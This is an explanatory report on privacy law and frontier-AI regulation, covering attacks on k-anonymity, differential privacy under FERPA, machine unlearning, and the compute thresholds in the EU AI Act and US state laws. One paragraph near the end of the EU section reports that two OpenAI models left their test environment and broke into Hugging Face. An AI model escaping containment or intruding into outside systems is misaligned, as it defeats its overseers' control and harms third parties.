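Cohen (2022) answered that reply with a stronger attack in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*. Good software hides no more than it has to, and this gives away information. Suppose the software makes two records match by hiding whether each person is old. If both people had been old, or both young, it would not have needed to hide anything. The attacker therefore knows that one is old and the other is not.

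Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, attacks based on this idea isolate many people at once and almost always succeed. The attacks work even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier, which defenders of k-anonymity had assumed was safe. The proofs show that the safety of a k-anonymous table depends on features of the data that the definition of k-anonymity does not cover. Because they use specially constructed data, they do not show that every k-anonymous table is vulnerable.

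Cohen also attacked a real dataset. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform. Their experts chose k = 5 to comply with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US law on student records. They checked 17 sets of columns separately. One set was the list of courses each student took, and each of the others combined gender, year of birth and country with activity in a single course.

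When Cohen combined all 17 sets, 33,925 students were unique. Many students had left out their gender or year of birth, and after allowing for this, 9,125 were still certain to be unique. The data also failed the experts' own condition, since 245 students were unique by their courses alone. This was probably because the experts had deleted some records after checking that set.

Cohen then paid about $120 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruitment tools and searched for 135 students whose course certificates made them stand out. Three of them had matching profiles, and the data showed that each had failed to complete at least one course. An ethics board did not allow Cohen to contact them, but Cohen estimates that the matches are 90 to 95 per cent certain. The attack required no special skill, and Cohen attributes its low success rate mainly to missing data, not to k-anonymity.

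### A proof about student records

Cohen and Nissim used a requirement weaker than the law's to show that a technique breaks the law, but showing that a technique complies takes a requirement at least as strict as the law's. *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues, 2018) uses such a requirement to argue that differential privacy satisfies FERPA.

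FERPA allows schools to publish "directory information", such as names, but protects most other personal information, including anything that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" identify a student "with reasonable certainty". This standard leaves many cases unclear. For example, a school clearly may not publish all nine digits of a student's Social Security number, but the rules do not specify whether it may publish three.

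Wherever the law allowed several readings, Nissim and colleagues took the strictest instead of trying to find the correct one. For example, the regulations do not specify how skilled an attacker schools must guard against, so the researchers assumed a very skilled one with ample resources. If a technique protects students under these assumptions, it also protects them under any milder reading.

They then described the law as a game, a common method in cryptography. The attacker receives the directory information and the published statistics, and wins by correctly linking a named student to a protected fact. The game measures how much the statistics improve the attacker's chances, because an attacker can win even if the school has leaked nothing. For example, if gender is the protected fact and the student's name is Susan, the attacker will nearly always win without seeing any statistics.

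Differential privacy limits that improvement to a factor of e^ε. If an attacker would have put the probability that Susan failed a course at 10 per cent, statistics with an epsilon of 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most about 11 per cent. With an epsilon of 2, the limit is 74 per cent. The proof holds for both values, and FERPA does not specify which of them amounts to "reasonable certainty".

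### What a court would have to accept

A judge could accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion, because the proof depends on having found the strictest plausible reading of the law, and a later case might adopt a stricter one. Nissim and colleagues chose their method partly because other lawyers could dispute any single reading, but the method covers only the readings they thought of.

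The judge would also have to accept the Census Bureau's reading of Title 13, under which a disclosure is only what outsiders learn from a person's own record. If a school publishes a noisy count showing that nearly everyone in Susan's class failed, her parents' lawyer might call that a disclosure, even though the count would have been almost the same without her record.

A proof that a method is differentially private does not guarantee that a product using it protects people's privacy. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that approved Dual EC, published guidance on how to evaluate claims of differential privacy. NIST warns that epsilon is only one of the things to check. Another is the unit that the guarantee protects. If a taxi company promises an epsilon of 0.1 per trip, a passenger with 100 trips in the data has a total epsilon of 10. The guarantee then allows one trip to change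 the probability of a published result by a factor of up to about 1.1, and all of the passenger's trips together to change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The guidance also covers faulty software and poor security for the original data, which no theorem about the published statistics can fix. It does not set a legal limit for epsilon.

Some people object that proofs of this kind could shield organisations that collect data. A company could record everyone's movements, publish a few noisy statistics and advertise that it provably complies with privacy law. The proof would cover only the statistics, not whether the company should have collected the movements, how long it keeps them or which employees can see them. The company would probably also choose epsilon. This is a good reason to keep proofs about publication separate from the rest of privacy law. It is a weaker objection to formal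 methods in general, since Cohen and Nissim's result about k-anonymity removes a defence that data collectors could have used.

Nissim wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, would find the reasoning convincing. European law has since given more weight to who is trying to identify the person, a factor the model does not include.

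### Identifiable by whom?

In 2017 the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, transferred the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The Board later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment, and passed some of their comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, a practice called pseudonymisation. Only the Board could link the codes to people. The EU's data protection supervisor held that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

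Ruling on the case in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying the people concerned. But it also held that the Board's duty to inform people depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and the Board could identify everyone.

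The same file can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. Cohen and Nissim treat security as a property of the technique that produces the file, so their test does not depend on who will read it. A technique that protects people against every possible reader would also satisfy the Court. But a company can now argue, without using a mathematical definition, that data are anonymous in its hands simply because someone else keeps the key.

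Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR, as part of a package described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal, which could have brought a technical definition into the law.

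On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed to keep the existing definition rather than adopt the new one, and to add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Although the governments kept the definition, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes their position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training.

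### Erasure as retraining

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and California law includes a similar right. Removing the data's influence from an AI model already trained on it is much harder than simply deleting a row from a database.

Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Deleting a model would be disproportionate if one person among millions asked for erasure. Since 2015 computer scientists have worked on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove particular training data from a model with less computation than rebuilding it from scratch.

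Most attempts to prove erasure define success by comparison with retraining. After deleting a record, the company should have the model it would have obtained by using the same training method on the same data without that record. Approximate versions allow a small difference between the two models. This definition seems to match what erasure means, and a company can always meet it by retraining without the record, if it can afford to.

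Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose five people earn 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros, and a website publishes their median salary, 40,000. Alice, who earns 60,000, asks the site to delete her data. If the site uses the lower of the two middle salaries as the median of the remaining four, it now publishes 35,000. Alice has learned another person's exact salary by exercising her right to erasure.

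They acknowledge that a critic could blame the median, which reveals somebody's salary even if nobody deletes anything. They therefore looked for a statistic that is safe to publish once. One example is the number of categories whose record count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person can change this number by at most 1, so adding a little noise protects everyone.

Suppose an attacker has put three records into a category and wants to know whether a particular person is also in it. The category contains three or four records, with a remainder of 0 or 1, so the published figure does not include it. The attacker then deletes two of the three records. That leaves one or two records, and the published figure rises by 1 only if the person is there. Noise hides a single change, but the attacker can repeat this across many categories and combine the answers. Using a more elaborate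 statistic, Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

These statistics are artificial, and nobody has shown that deletion requests expose people in this way in a commercial AI model. But the result shows that retraining is not safe by definition. A rule requiring companies to behave "as if retrained without the data" would in some cases require them to leak information.

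Stricter definitions already existed. One requires that everyone else see what they would have seen if Alice had never taken part. Not even a public noticeboard can meet this requirement, because people may have read her message before she removed it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose that deletion requests should reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what follows from the original output and the deleted records. A noticeboard meets this condition, and so does an exact total. However, if a published total of salaries falls from 215,000 to 155,000 euros when Alice leaves, everyone can work out that she earned 60,000. The new definition protects the people who stay, so it could only supplement a definition of erasure.

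Another objection is that retraining may not give people what they wanted from the law. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers tend to confuse removing data from a model with controlling what the model produces. Suppose a man asks a developer to delete his blog, which mentions his illness. The developer retrains the model without the blog, which meets the mathematical definition exactly, but the model can still reveal the illness because a newspaper article in the training data also mentions it. If the developer instead added a filter that blocked any answer about the man's health, that would probably help him more, but it would not meet the definition because the blog would still have influenced the model.

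Whether the model itself contains personal data partly determines which of these the GDPR requires. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

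## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations as a sign of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act starts from a number to decide which AI models might endanger society as a whole. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This presumption is only one step in a longer legal test, and the European Commission can decide that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk or that one below it does.

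### Articles 51 and 52

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Systemic risk has to come from high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

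That definition is open-ended because it doesn't specify which capabilities count or how to compare models. Article 51 therefore adds the compute threshold as a simpler test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies both. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

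Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. The notification gives this estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached it.

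The provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on its own safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

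The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include the model's size and number of business users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold and add other indicators, but the European Parliament and the member states can block such changes.

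The Act has built-in corrections for a threshold that covers too many models or too few. A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. US officials did something similar to designation when they restricted the H20 chip by letter.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives the training compute:

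C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
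|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of handling long texts. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the formula's result was only about 6 per cent too low.

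DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Counting all the parameters would put its training at 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. Counting only the parameters each token uses, as Erben and colleagues recommend, gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's hardware figures support the lower number. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which could perform 9.9 × 10^24 operations at full 16-bit speed. The lower estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at 33 per cent of full speed, within the typical range of 20 to 60 per cent.

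Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than 11 times as many as its competitor DeepSeek-V3. The presumption covers GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-V3, so the Commission would have to designate DeepSeek-V3 to impose the extra duties on it.

Near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether a model's estimate exceeds it. In the earlier example, the formula gave 9.6 × 10^24 and the hardware estimate was 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, here 9.98 × 10^24, or 0.2 per cent below the threshold. The European Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could then honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. This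 tolerance is sensible for an estimate made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks.

The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers have, whereas the US measure of chip performance gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

### What "cumulative" includes

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. The Act's explanatory text says this covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning is later training that adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of responding.

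The explanatory text leaves many cases open, and the Commission and its outside experts did not settle all of them in the same way:

| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data are specific to the model in training |
| Generating synthetic data that are public | Does not count | Does not count |
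| Failed or exploratory experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | Does not normally count |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Training models that the provider later merges | Counts | Counts, with any shared starting model counted once |

Whether to count the operations used to generate training data can matter more than everything else in the table. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took 10^11. A count that excluded the search would have included less than a five-hundredth of the operations.

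Developers now use a related method, reinforcement learning, to train language models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The guidelines have no separate rule for this method, but they count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. They also state that if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the computation used for failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too.

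In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". There are practical reasons to leave the teacher's own training out of the smaller model's count, since nobody knows how to work out what share of that training improved the smaller model, and the teacher may belong to another company. But the count can then be far lower than the computation behind the smaller model's abilities.

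Merging causes the opposite problem. If a provider averages the weights of two separately trained models, the count may nearly double while the capabilities improve only a little. Erben and colleagues worry that this could discourage useful research. They also disagree with the Commission about how to count operations for a mixture of experts built from existing models. If ten models took 10^25 operations each, the total under the Commission's guidelines would be 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's 10^25. They expect such questions to keep coming up, because new training techniques can appear within a year.

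### Smaller models and modified models

The Act also sets lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, for every general-purpose model. Its explanatory text suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general-purpose. The Commission replaced this description with its indicator of 10^23 operations.

The two tests can give different results. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the indicator. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, above the indicator. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, partly because its examples then included several small models. It raised the figure after deciding that the Act was not meant for those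 models, which academics and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

A system can meet the indicator without being general-purpose, or miss it and still be general-purpose. For example, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

The Commission uses another compute threshold to indicate when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The modification must have used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other.

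Few modifications come close to the one-third indicator. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of Meta's own fine-tuning stages for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. In another case they examined, the Allen Institute for AI adapted the same model to people's preferences. One stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, one part in 80,000 of the original training, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the total compute for the later training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1, a quarter as much as the initial training took. Another company making the same change would have stayed under the indicator, even though the change greatly improved the model's reasoning.

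The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". If DeepSeek makes the change itself, the rule does not apply, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one main training run as the same model.

### Is compute a good proxy?

Regulators want to know about a dangerous model before anyone uses it, when nobody can yet test what it does. Training compute is one of the few relevant quantities available that early. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will pass the threshold. An outsider can partly check a developer's compute figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without learning the company's methods. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold also spares small companies.

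Training compute is a partial guide to a model's capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Models trained with more compute also tend to do better on average across many tests. But compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, which is a serious limitation if the danger comes from one ability, such as finding flaws in software.

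Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less training, as DeepSeek did. Defenders of the threshold reply that companies have mostly used these savings to build more capable models rather than to cut spending, so the most advanced models still tend to be those trained with the most compute. That supports using the threshold to identify the most advanced models, but it can miss models that reach the same worrying capabilities a year or two later with less compute.

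Another criticism is that the Act counts only computation before deployment, although long chains of reasoning can improve a trained model's answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that compute thresholds in the EU and the United States, and comparable British benchmarks, all ignored computation at run time. Ansari also points to software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory. The same model, with the same count, can therefore do much more in one product than in another. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whose work Ansari summarises, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

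Erben and colleagues answer that these later improvements seem to need extensive pre-training first. They cite an experiment in which specialised training raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. But small models still appeared to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across subjects. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing old base models and improved them with little extra compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, though they noted that the link between pre-training and capability had weakened.

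The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Ansari accepts training compute as a useful first filter, and Erben and colleagues do not expect it to catch everything, since the Commission can designate the models it misses. The stronger criticism is that designation lacks the main advantage of a threshold, which is that providers above it have to come forward on their own. With designation, officials have to notice a model and assess its capabilities themselves, usually after the model exists.

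### A fixed number and a moving frontier

EU legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, when it identified the most advanced models well. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model that year, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold. The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to figures that Epoch AI was still publishing in September 2026. The largest known training run then was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the threshold. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it probably still ranked first because companies now disclose so little.

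Epoch AI has identified 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might be above it. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI does not count variants of a model separately. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to believe they passed the threshold.

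When a developer reveals too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often estimates the number of operations from benchmark scores. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives 1.6 × 10^25 operations for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so the true figure could easily be about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly which models the presumption covers, even though the rule is a single number.

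Forecasts vary even more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator can examine only a limited number. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26.

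A threshold of 10^26 would go out of date in the same way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also discuss tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would now give 5 × 10^25. A threshold set this way would keep up with the technology, but a company planning a training run could not be sure which rules would apply when the run finished.

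If the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, it has to rise with them. But covering every model that can do what worried legislators in 2023 would mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability drops to a third each year, after three years a model will need only 3.7 × 10^23 operations to do what once took 10^25.

The Act's wording favours the first aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission does not regard them as a fixed level. But a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safe when a better model appears. It becomes safer only if society adapts, for instance by using AI to strengthen its defences, and nobody can calculate that adaptation from training compute.

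Until the 10^25 threshold changes, the procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk has to correct for the threshold being out of date. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 can reasonably argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It still has to notify the Commission, supply the evidence and comply until the Commission decides, and the Commission has to decide each case separately.

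In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were due to pass the threshold in the following months. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

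The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about models that no provider has reported.

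Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission considers later versions to be the same model if they are built on the same training run, so that deadline may also apply to some newer versions.

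The Act can apply to a model that a company has never released to the public, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Under the guidelines, a model used only internally counts as being on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research before release is outside the definition, so there may be disputes about when research ends.

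In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. An Article 52 notification could not have warned the office, because it gives an estimate of the computation used to train a model and does not describe what the model does.

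## US frontier AI rules: compute combined with revenue, and control without a number

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. All three reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal government has acted without publishing a numerical threshold. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and other companies could not tell from any statute or regulation which models might be next.

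### From an executive order to a veto

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to inform the government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Including integer operations closed a possible loophole, because chips can also do some of the arithmetic on whole numbers. The EU's threshold does not mention integer operations.

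For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24, roughly ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The order required the Commerce Department to replace both numbers with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

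California's legislature had meanwhile borrowed the general threshold for a bill called SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill applied only if the training also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The chip in the earlier examples, running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, so the bill would apply. At $1 an hour, it costs $69 million, and a developer could perform 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold automatically.

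Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. ESM3 supports his point about specialised models, since SB 1047 had dropped the separate threshold for biological models. But a regulator cannot know before training how people will use a model. Newsom did not propose another measure in his veto message that would be available that early, and a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold.

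### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

That law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose information. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model must also be trained on broad data, produce general output and be usable for a wide range of tasks, so a protein model would probably fall outside the law however much computation its training used.

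New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

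| Rule | Compute threshold | Modified models | Test based on money | Agency's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Not specified | None | Commerce Department sets and updates the conditions |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | Fine-tuned versions covered from 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Training cost above $100 million | State agency updates the compute thresholds yearly from 2027 |
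| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning counts towards the total, distillation not named | Revenue above $500 million, for extra duties | Department of Technology recommends changes yearly |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Department of Financial Services makes rules |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Generally follows SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Emergency management agency administers the law |

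SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a small company uses 10^24 operations to adapt a freely available model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The adapted model is a frontier model because the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold, and the small company used only a fraction of that. On the most natural reading, the company does not have to report, although a regulator could argue that the original run also counts toward the company's own total.

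Distillation is a bigger omission. As first passed, New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A company might spend $208 million at $1 an hour to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then $14 million to distil it into one that took 2 × 10^25. The original act would have covered both models. After New York adopted California's definition, the act covered only the larger one, so amendments meant to make the law more specific also created this gap.

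### What the revenue test adds

Every frontier developer in California must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer must also write and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

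The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that California might then need another law. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, and SB 53 does not resolve it.

Revenue has some advantages over compute as a proxy. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and it can hardly avoid the test by moving its research into a subsidiary, because affiliates count. It is also unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. Nor does its revenue fall when someone finds a more efficient way to train models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models, on the grounds that the main task for now is to help the government and the public understand the risks of cutting-edge development.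 Some of those risks, such as theft of an unreleased model, depend on how a company operates, not only on what it sells.

A laboratory funded by investors can train an enormous model before it has any revenue. The state laws also apply the revenue test only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, which gives up much of the protection the test could offer as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $83 million to train a highly capable model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, it uses better methods to train an equally capable successor with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

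| Test | Original model | Equally capable successor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Covered | Missed |
| SB 1047 | Missed, because it cost too little | Missed |
| SB 53, basic report | Covered | Missed |
| SB 53, duties of large developers | Missed, because revenue is too low | Missed |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Covered | Covered |

SB 53 places more duties on covered companies with high revenue, but compute still determines which models those duties cover. If a company with billions in revenue had trained the original model, all of the law's duties would have applied to the company. It would remain a large frontier developer after training the successor, because it has trained a frontier model. But the successor would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a report.

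California has planned for its numerical thresholds to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute and revenue over a test of what a model can do. Unlike the European Commission, the department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change.

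### Audits in Illinois

Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

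No employer can fail New York City's hiring audits, which produce a ratio but have no pass mark. In Illinois, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, so an audit can point to a breach. However, state laws of this type leave the central definition to the company. Under SB 53, which the Illinois law generally follows, each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor can establish that a company kept to its thresholds, but a company with lax thresholds may pass more easily than one with strict ones. Companies publish the frameworks that contain these thresholds, so outsiders can at least compare them.

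### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could review the most capable models before release. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Officials were to use capability benchmarks to identify these models, but the law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the benchmarks might never become public because they would be classified.

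A week later Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

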